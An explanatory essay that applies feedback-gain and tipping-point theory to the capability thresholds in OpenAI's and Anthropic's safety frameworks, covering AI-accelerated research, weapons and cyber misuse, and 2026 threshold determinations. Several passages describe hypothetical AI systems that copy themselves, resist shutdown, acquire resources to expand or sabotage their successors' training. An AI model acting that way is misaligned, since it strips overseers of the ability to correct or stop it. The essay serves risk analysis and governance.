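# Which AI capability thresholds could be tipping points

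## What makes a threshold a tipping point?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions, such as tighter security or limits on release. These thresholds may concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI system's ability to do AI research, copy itself onto new machines, or earn money to buy computing power. A tipping point, by contrast, is a critical point beyond which a system's own feedback carries it into a different regime. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* traces the term to the study of changing ethnic populations in American communities. Ecologists and climate scientists later adopted it. A developer can set a capability threshold by writing it down, but whether that threshold is also a tipping point depends on how the world behaves.

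### Thresholds in a system and lines that people choose

Environmental science has well-developed terms for this difference. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) listed nine kinds of human pressure on the planet that they thought needed limits, and put numbers on seven. They define a threshold as an intrinsic feature of a system, a point where its behaviour changes abruptly whether or not anyone has found it. A boundary is a value that people choose, set at a distance from a suspected threshold or, where no global threshold is known, from a level they consider dangerous. Research can narrow down where a threshold lies, but how far short of it to set the boundary depends on how much risk a society will accept, which Rockström and colleagues call a normative judgement.

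Ocean acidification has both a chemical threshold and a chosen boundary on one scale. Corals and many molluscs build their skeletons and shells from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. When seawater's aragonite saturation value falls below 1, aragonite dissolves unless the animal has some protection. Rockström and colleagues set their boundary much higher, at about 2.75, which is 80% of the pre-industrial value of 3.44. They wanted to keep polar waters above 1 and conditions adequate for most corals, and they described their choice of boundary as subjective. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) raised the boundary to 2.86 based on a better estimate of pre-industrial conditions, but the chemical threshold stayed at 1. The ocean was at 2.84, so it had crossed the new boundary but not the old one.

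Other boundaries are not based on a known global threshold. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues set the land boundary at 15% of ice-free land under crops, although they thought a global threshold unlikely. By 2025 the land boundary was instead 75% of original forest cover. The 2025 boundary for synthetic chemicals is zero released without adequate safety testing, which is more a rule about conduct than an estimate of a natural threshold. The Antarctic ozone hole did involve a true threshold, which was crossed unexpectedly. But Rockström and colleagues set their boundary for ozone outside the polar regions, where they saw no clear threshold, because thinning there would harm far more people.

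This doesn't make the boundaries arbitrary, and a boundary can be a good place to stop even if no threshold lies near it. But AI developers use "capability threshold" for what *Planetary Boundaries* calls a boundary. Determining whether a natural threshold lies near it requires separate evidence about feedback.

### Feedback and gain

In a feedback loop, a change in a quantity sets off a chain of effects that changes the same quantity again. For example, melting sea ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight, and the warmth melts more ice.

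Almost everything then depends on how much comes back. Gain is the share of a small increase that returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose something outside the loop pushes the quantity up by one unit and the gain is 0.5. Half a unit returns, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches 2. For any gain *g* between zero and one the sum is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

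so a gain of 0.8 turns one unit into 5. The same formula turns up in Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review of sudden shifts in ecosystems, climate, medicine and finance. They consider a system that receives a fixed input each period and carries over a fraction of its previous state, and its average is the input divided by one minus that fraction.

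| Gain | Total after 10 trips | Total after 50 trips | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 1,280 | no limit |

The gain of a feedback loop is the fraction of an increase that returns after one trip around the loop. If the gain is below one, an initial increase of one unit eventually adds up to a finite total. That total doubles each time the gap between the gain and one halves, from 5 units at a gain of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. At a gain of exactly one, every trip adds another whole unit, and above one, each trip adds more than the last. The critical point is a gain of one, above which small increases compound instead of dying out.

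A feedback loop with a gain of 0.9 can look dramatic because it multiplies every outside push by ten. But the push still causes all of the change, and the growth stops, after a delay, when the pushing stops. In describing climate tipping elements, *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* (2025) similarly separates feedback that amplifies change caused by people from feedback that drives further change by itself.

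The sum has no limit only if the gain stays constant, but in real systems the gain falls as the quantity grows. A clouding lake has less clear water left to cloud, and a spreading disease has fewer people left to infect. Growth ends when the gain falls to one or below. Two systems can therefore cross the same critical point and end up in very different states.

### The lake and the epidemic

A shallow lake can be clear or turbid, and each condition tends to preserve itself. In clear water, plants cover the bottom and hold the mud down. Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms and towns feed algae, which cloud the water. If the water gets cloudy enough, the plants die from lack of light, and without them the mud stirs up and clouds the water further. For a long time, more pollution makes the lake only a little murkier, but then a small further increase turns it from clear to turbid.

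Cutting pollution back to the level just before the change does not clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear are gone. This is hysteresis, where undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. It is also common in climate models. According to *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), an ice sheet or ocean current will often not recover when the pressure on it returns to its pre-industrial value.

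Mathematically, the lake's tipping point is a fold. Over a range of conditions, the system has two stable states with an unstable state between them, and it moves towards whichever stable state is on its side of the unstable one. As conditions worsen, the unstable state moves closer to the stable state the system is in. At the fold, these two states meet and disappear, and the nearest remaining stable state is far away.

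Scheffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with an equation for a harvested population, and it gives the fold some numbers. Think of a fish stock *X* in waters that can hold 10 units, with *c* as the maximum harvest rate:

d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*/10) − *cX*²/(*X*² + 1)

The first term is natural growth, which slows as the water fills up, and the second is the catch. Dividing the catch by the stock gives the capture rate per fish, *h* = *cX*/(*X*² + 1). While the stock is above 1, *h* rises as the stock shrinks, because the catch falls proportionally less than the stock. At a given *h* the stock settles at 10(1 − *h*), so there is a feedback loop in which a small loss of fish raises *h* and the higher *h* causes a further loss. The loop's gain is ten times the rate at which *h* rises as the stock falls, or 10*c*(*X*² − 1)/(*X*² + 1)².

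The steady-state gain rises with the harvest rate. At *c* = 1 the stock settles near 8.9 with a gain of about 0.12. At *c* = 2 it settles near 7.3 with a gain of 0.35, and at *c* = 2.5 near 5.8 with a gain of 0.67. The gain reaches one at roughly *c* = 2.60, when the stock is still at 4.8, nearly half of what the water can hold. Just beyond that, the stock collapses to about 0.4. Lowering the harvest rate to 2.5, or even to 2, does not bring the fish back. The rate has to fall below about 1.79 before the stock recovers, and the stock then climbs to 7.7. Between 1.79 and 2.60, the same harvest rate can leave the stock either high or collapsed, depending on its history.

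An epidemic also has a critical point at a gain of one, where the gain is the average number of people each case infects. If the gain is 0.8, a single imported case leads on average to 5 cases, including the first, and the outbreak ends. The arithmetic is the same as in the table. If the gain is above one, the outbreak can grow. But the gain drops as the disease spreads, because for many diseases people who have recovered are immune, so fewer people remain susceptible.

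The size of the epidemic therefore rises from almost nothing, without a jump, as the average number of people each early case infects passes one. In the standard textbook model, where people mix evenly and immunity lasts, a disease eventually reaches about 2% of the population if that number is 1.01, 18% if it is 1.1, 58% if it is 1.5, and 80% if it is 2. Cases decline once precautions push the number back below one, and it doesn't have to fall much further first. Scheffer and colleagues describe the mathematics of such a crossing, in which two equilibria meet and exchange stability, so the new stable state begins right beside the old one.

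*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) takes its terms for this contrast from the mathematicians Thompson and Sieber. A crossing is "safe" when the system moves to a nearby state and "dangerous" when it ends up in one unrelated to where it was. The epidemic is safe in this sense and the lake is dangerous, although "safe" refers only to distance and an epidemic can kill a great many people. A safe crossing leaves more room for error. A slight overshoot of the critical point with the disease produces a small outbreak that health authorities can still act on, while with a similar overshoot the fishery loses nine tenths of its stock.

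### How much the definition should require

Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in the definition of a tipping point. In 2008, Timothy Lenton and colleagues gave a broad definition for the climate, which the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) restates as a critical value of a control parameter beyond which a tiny disturbance produces a significant change in the system. This definition doesn't specify what drives the change or whether it is reversible. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues surveyed the literature of several disciplines and proposed a narrower definition in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (2018). Van Ginkel (2020) quotes their definition, in which small changes set off a nonlinear process that is driven by feedback inside the system and inevitably leads to a qualitatively different state, often irreversibly.

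The narrower definition is more useful for AI because the broad one could include any ability that improves sharply, as AI abilities often do. The word "often" in the narrower definition makes irreversibility something to look for but not a requirement, so a system that can return to its earlier state may still qualify.

A system can tip before conditions reach a critical level, although both definitions can suggest that danger begins only there. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a system can tip. In the first, as in the fishery, slowly changing conditions reach a critical value. In the second, a random shock pushes the system across the border between two stable states before conditions reach that value. The shock needed becomes smaller as the border moves closer to the system's current state.

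Finally, a system can tip because conditions change too fast. The stable state moves as conditions change, and the system follows behind. In the simplest version, the system closes any gap at a rate *m* and tips if the gap exceeds *d*. If the stable state moves at a steady speed *r*, the gap settles at *r*/*m*, so the system tips when *r* exceeds *m* × *d*. If *m* is 0.5 a year and *d* is 2 units, the critical speed is 1 unit a year. Below that speed, conditions can change by any amount without tipping the system. The formula can also set the critical speed too high. In one of the nonlinear examples that Ashwin and colleagues work through, using the full distance to the border as *d* makes it four times too high, because the pull back towards the stable state weakens as the gap widens. A threshold defined only as a level of ability would miss the danger from rapid change.

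### Four tests for an AI threshold

These ideas give four questions to put to any capability threshold.

1. Does the quantity feed its own growth? It should be possible to trace the loop link by link, from a rise in an ability (or in the number of running copies, or in the money an AI system controls) back to a further rise in the same thing.
2. Is there a critical value? A loop whose gain is 0.3 and has no prospect of rising only amplifies outside effort. The evidence needed is an estimate of the gain and some account of what would bring it to one.
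3. Does behaviour change in kind beyond that value? Faster growth of the same sort is not enough. In the epidemic the change is from outbreaks that end by themselves to outbreaks that spread until something stops them.
4. Is the change hard to reverse? The test is whether restoring the earlier conditions restores the earlier state, as it does for the spread of a disease and does not for the lake. The answer can be a matter of degree.

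The first question is whether there is a feedback loop, because without one there is no gain to estimate. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since a steep curve looks like a tipping point on a graph. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a small disturbance can cause a large change without a critical transition if the system is very sensitive over a certain range. Take an AI system that must complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake. It finishes 12% of its attempts if it gets each step right 90% of the time, and 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A developer might reasonably place a capability threshold in that range, because the system goes from mostly useless to mostly reliable across it. But finishing the task does not make the next attempt more reliable, so there is no feedback, the gain is zero, and the steep response fails the first test.

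## What do the published AI capability thresholds measure?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each publish capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. OpenAI's thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

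OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for most abilities. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must then be in place during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic sets a single threshold for each danger.

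The last column of the table below applies only the first of the four tests, whether a loop could exist at all.

| Ability | Developer and level | What the threshold measures | Could that quantity feed its own growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI, High; Anthropic | Help for people with basic technical training | No |
| New chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI, Critical; Anthropic | Help that lets an expert create a new threat, or production without human intervention (OpenAI); replacement of world-leading specialists (Anthropic) | No |
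| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | Removal of bottlenecks that keep attacks from growing in number | Not by itself |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Critical | Attacks on well-defended systems by unknown flaws or new strategies, with little or no human direction | Not by itself |
| Sabotage by an AI system | Anthropic | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | Possibly, if the system influences how its successors are trained |
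| AI research | OpenAI, High | Staff equivalent: one skilled engineering assistant for every researcher | Yes |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace of progress | Yes |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replacement of the whole research staff, or twice the earlier pace of progress | Yes |
| Autonomous replication | OpenAI, no level set | Survival, copying and resistance to shutdown, without a number | Yes, because copies can make copies |
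| Resource acquisition | OpenAI, no level set | Obtaining the means to keep running and expand, without an amount | Yes, if the proceeds pay for more systems that earn |

Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattack, replication or resource acquisition. For weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how much a model helps people. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a well-funded team do without a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Research is the only ability with both a plausible feedback loop and a stated threshold.

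### The wording of the research thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it helps the company as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The specific safeguard OpenAI lists at this level is tighter security. OpenAI describes the level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for progress on the larger safety investments that the Critical level will need.

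A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator. It also reaches that level if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, so half a year would produce about 6.5 generations instead of 1.3. OpenAI's rule at this level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

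Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This would not necessarily speed up research, since a company could in principle replace its staff one for one and progress at the same rate.

The second route is "dramatic acceleration", and it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power.

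Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double, and perhaps ten times as fast once the easier discoveries had been made. Converting between OpenAI's staff equivalent and Anthropic's speed-up factor therefore requires a model of how research works.

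### A speed-up factor is not a gain

Neither company states its research threshold as a gain. A speed-up factor measures how fast progress is now, whereas the gain measures how large a further increase a small increase in speed causes, relative to the original increase, so the same speed-up factor can occur with very different gains.

Suppose two laboratories keep their staff and computing power fixed, so that only AI changes their pace. At laboratory A, early AI tools give a large boost, but each rise in the speed-up factor leads to a further rise half as large one model generation later, which is a gain of 0.5. Laboratory B gets a smaller boost at the start, but each rise leads to a further rise 1.5 times as large, which is a gain of 1.5.

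| Model generation | Speed-up factor at A (gain 0.5) | Speed-up factor at B (gain 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

Both laboratories reach Anthropic's factor of two in the third generation. By then A has almost stopped accelerating, and it never gets past about 2.14, while B goes on to pass OpenAI's factor of five. B's gain was above one from the beginning, when its speed-up factor was only 1.2 and A looked more worrying. A system can therefore reach a factor of two well after passing the critical point, or without ever passing it.

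Anthropic's condition on causes does take the loop into account. It requires that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration", so a single speedup with no prospect of more should not count. But the two laboratories above would both be accelerating when measured. Telling them apart requires estimating how large each rise is compared with the one before, and Anthropic does not specify such an estimate.

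A speed-up factor better fits a different danger, which is that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than OpenAI's oversight can identify and reduce them. OpenAI states this worry about its Critical level. It resembles a system that tips because conditions change too fast for it to follow. OpenAI gives a figure for the speed of AI progress but none for the speed of oversight. A company might manage five times the pace of 2024 if its safety work had also become five times faster, but even twice the pace might be too much if its safety work had not sped up.

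Who decides whether a model has reached the level is also in dispute. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define what would make a research agent superhuman, and that existing systems already beat people at some narrow tasks. According to the safety report for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, outside bodies tested for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing.

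### What happened to replication and resource acquisition

Both companies gave more prominence to replication in their first frameworks. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adjust to obstacles. A new version replaced that policy in October 2024, and the company's focus moved to AI research. AI for Less Suffering quotes a March 2025 announcement in which Anthropic split its research threshold into two levels, the full automation of entry-level research work and a dramatic acceleration in what it called effective scaling. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition again in April 2026, after readers found the language about doubling the rate of progress unclear. By July the policy had the single research threshold described above and none for replication.

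OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Its Model Autonomy category covered self-improvement, replication and the ability to act for long periods without direction. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's scenario of a feedback loop, in which an AI "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". OpenAI feared a concentrated burst of gains that people could not anticipate or react to in time.

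In April 2025 OpenAI split this category up. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with High and Critical levels and the duties that come with them. Replication became a Research Category, OpenAI's term for abilities it studies but has not yet set levels for. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) also reported replication's move. Resource acquisition has no category of its own but is included in the definition of replication, as a model's ability to acquire resources "to maintain and scale its own operations".

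OpenAI's reason was that it did not yet have a mature enough account of how replication would cause severe harm. A Tracked Category must meet five criteria, including that the danger is measurable and that its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm criterion overlaps with hysteresis, and OpenAI cited a "potentially irremediable" risk when it gave self-improvement its own category. But OpenAI applied the criterion to the harm, not to the growth that leads up to it. A population of copies might do nothing harmful for months while becoming steadily harder to remove.

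OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow because the system must survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An AI system that spread by breaking into computers would not meet this definition, because cyberattack has its own category. Excluding it may avoid counting one danger twice, but it leaves no level at which the spread itself would trigger precautions.

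The natural measure of replication is the reproduction number, the average number of new running copies that one copy produces before it is shut down. This number is already a gain, so a threshold for replication could be set at the critical point itself. Oddly, OpenAI has given replication no number, although research has several and its gain is much harder to define.

### Which thresholds the companies have met

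In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the report's determinations, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models reached the Critical level for cyberattack and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. Astra, but not Sol, also reached the High level for self-improvement, the first model released outside the company to do so.

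OpenAI released the two models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening Astra's use inside the company, OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that can monitor the models' tasks and stop them. The High rating means OpenAI judged that Astra helps each of its researchers at least as much as a skilled assistant would. The rating does not measure how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result, or how much that model will add to the speedup.

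Anthropic's position changed more often during the year. In February it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey used as evidence was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI research speeding up greatly before it is fully automated. That case matters most for a feedback loop, because a loop only requires some of the extra capability to speed up research, which can happen while people still do part of the work.

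Anthropic's next risk report, in August, addressed the speed of progress directly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

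In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 times the earlier rate from 2 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

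In the same week, Anthropic warned investors in its share offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not taken part in METR's study, argued that Anthropic had already met it, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was plausibly the main reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised to report where the company stood against its policy. He also defended heavy redactions to METR's findings, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The redactions leave outsiders with little means of checking whether AI caused the faster progress, which is half of Anthropic's test.

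Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended filing, in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. Declaring early leaves time to prepare, but the declaration is a company's forecast about its own research, not a measurement showing that the doubling has happened.

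The declaration doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, the policy calls for security and monitoring measures for models past the research threshold, and for outside review when the company withholds important parts of a risk report.

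Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since committed to wait 14 days between training one model and using it to train the next. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, warned in India on 3 December that without intervention AI models might train their successors with no human oversight as early as 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. If a model generation takes 20 weeks, a 14-day wait lengthens it by a tenth, and if it takes four weeks, by half. A 90-day wait would make a four-week generation last about 17 weeks. Such a rule lengthens each generation but does not by itself reduce how much improvement feeds into the next, so a gain above one would stay above one.

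## Do thresholds for misuse involve any feedback?

A misuse threshold is a capability threshold that depends on how much a model would help people do serious harm. The thresholds for weapons and cyberattack are of this kind. The argument that they are not tipping points goes as follows:

1. A misuse threshold marks the level of ability at which expected harm becomes unacceptable.
2. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each one succeeds, times the damage from a success.
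3. None of these three quantities raises the model's own ability when it rises.
4. The threshold therefore has no critical point, and people could move it without contradicting any fact about the system.

The first three steps mostly hold. The fourth is right about the model, but its conclusion about the surrounding society is hasty, as the harder cases below show.

### Where the line comes from

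Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the results to help set capability thresholds. Deciding what is acceptable means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of precautions, under great uncertainty. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, although nothing in the reactor changes at either level.

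AI developers' safety frameworks mostly lack an explicit limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for stating how severe a harm must be to count without giving a probability for any specific danger.

The multiplication in the second step is standard in risk analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four factors, because it splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year at a serious crime and each has a 1% chance of success, so one success is expected. If a new model raises the chance to 3%, three are expected. At $10 million of damage each, expected harm rises from $10 million to $30 million a year. But the two extra successes do not improve the model or help to build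 its successor, so if nothing else changes, the expected number for the next year is still three.

A country willing to accept two expected successes a year would put its threshold where the model raises the chance to 2%. A more cautious country might choose 1.5%, even if the two agreed on every fact about the model. The harm can also change while the model stays the same. Koessler and colleagues note that it depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are and how well society has prepared. If better policing halves the number of attempts, the model with a 3% success rate causes 1.5 expected successes instead of three.

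Harm does affect models in one way, because a developer may tighten safeguards after an incident. METR (2026) points out that a company can do this even after releasing a model if it has kept the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. This feedback works against the original increase, so it cannot produce a critical point.

### A steep rise is still only a response

Expected harm can rise sharply with ability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, without further safeguards, if AI helped with planning and enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the necessary laboratory work. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This sevenfold increase comes entirely from more people being able to make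 an attempt and more of them choosing to. The figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher probability.

The same improvement in ability can also have a much larger effect at some levels of ability than at others, as it did for the AI system that had to complete 20 steps in a row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a smooth S-shaped curve to illustrate how harm could follow this pattern, though the curve has not been fitted to data. Even where the curve is steep, harm rises further only if the model improves further.

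Harm might still grow for some months after a release, while people learn to use the model and build tools around it. That growth is a delayed effect of a single release, and it ends when people have little left to learn.

Measuring the response means watching people use a model. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that imitated parts of virology research. The main outcome was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

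The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but with only nine completions in all, it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also designed an analysis of all five tasks, from which they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

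AI helps novices far more with work on a screen than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covered eight sets of written, multiple-choice and programming tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating these results as an upper limit on the danger.

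Such a trial measures how much AI changes people's success. Even a tenfold difference would not have been feedback gain, because the participants' successes did not affect the models' abilities. Two newer models were added to the trial partway through, but only because OpenAI and Anthropic happened to release them.

Forecasts also suggest that AI's effect weakens between the laboratory and an outbreak. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, 30 of them with strong forecasting records and the rest experts in biosecurity or virology. They asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with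 AI and 5% without, so a fivefold improvement in the laboratory corresponded to little more than a doubling of the risk. However, the same people had greatly overestimated AI's effect in the first trial, predicting a 27% success rate.

### Four harder cases

Some kinds of misuse start a process that feeds itself, such as the spread of a contagious disease, but that feedback is in the disease and the population it infects. Righetti assumes a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if it does, and both figures are the same with and without AI. In this calculation, AI makes the first infections more likely but doesn't change how many people each case infects. The point at which an outbreak sustains itself therefore doesn't correspond to any level of AI ability. A model that made a disease more contagious would be different, because it would strengthen the feedback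 itself.

Criminals who reinvest their proceeds are a more difficult case for the argument. Suppose that each attempt costs $100, a successful one brings in $6,000, and the criminals spend half of their takings on new attempts. The gain is the number of new attempts that one attempt pays for on average:

gain = share reinvested × chance of success × takings per success / cost per attempt

With these figures it is 30 times the chance of success, and reaches one at a success rate of 3.33%.

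| Chance of success | Expected successes in the first 100 attempts | Gain of the criminal business | Eventual attempts, including the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.3 | about 143 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.6 | 250 |
| 3% | 3 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 4 | 1.2 | no limit while the gain lasts |

Each extra percentage point adds one success to the first 100 attempts, but going from 3% to 4% also takes the business past a critical point. The feedback loop is still in the business and does not raise the model's ability, but a better model could push the gain above one. Growth would then continue until victims became scarcer or more careful, or the police caught up. If the success rate fell back below 3.33%, the business would shrink again, so this tipping point would be fairly easy to reverse.

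The usual risk calculation would leave out this feedback. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray and colleagues separate three ways in which AI can help attackers: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and larger or better-defended targets. They estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. None of these factors represents attackers using one year's proceeds to fund the next year's attacks. Murray and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time.

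Rivalry between states can create a feedback loop in AI capability itself. One government builds a stronger model for cyberattack, a second responds with a stronger one, and the first responds in turn. Suppose each government adds 8 units of capability for every 10 the other adds. An initial 10 units then leads the first government to add 6.4 more after a full round, so the gain is 0.64 and the race settles down. If each adds 12 for every 10, the gain is 1.44, and the race speeds up until money, computing power or political support runs short. The third step of the argument fails for rival states because one side's capability does lead to more capability.

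This loop, however, depends on how strongly governments react to each other. A government may respond to a rival's model long before anyone uses it to do harm, and well below any published threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat misuse and competition as separate routes to catastrophe, though they allow that competition may weaken safeguards. Crossing a misuse threshold could still matter if the announcement alarmed a rival. The effect might also be hard to undo, because withdrawing the first model would not make the rival give up its own.

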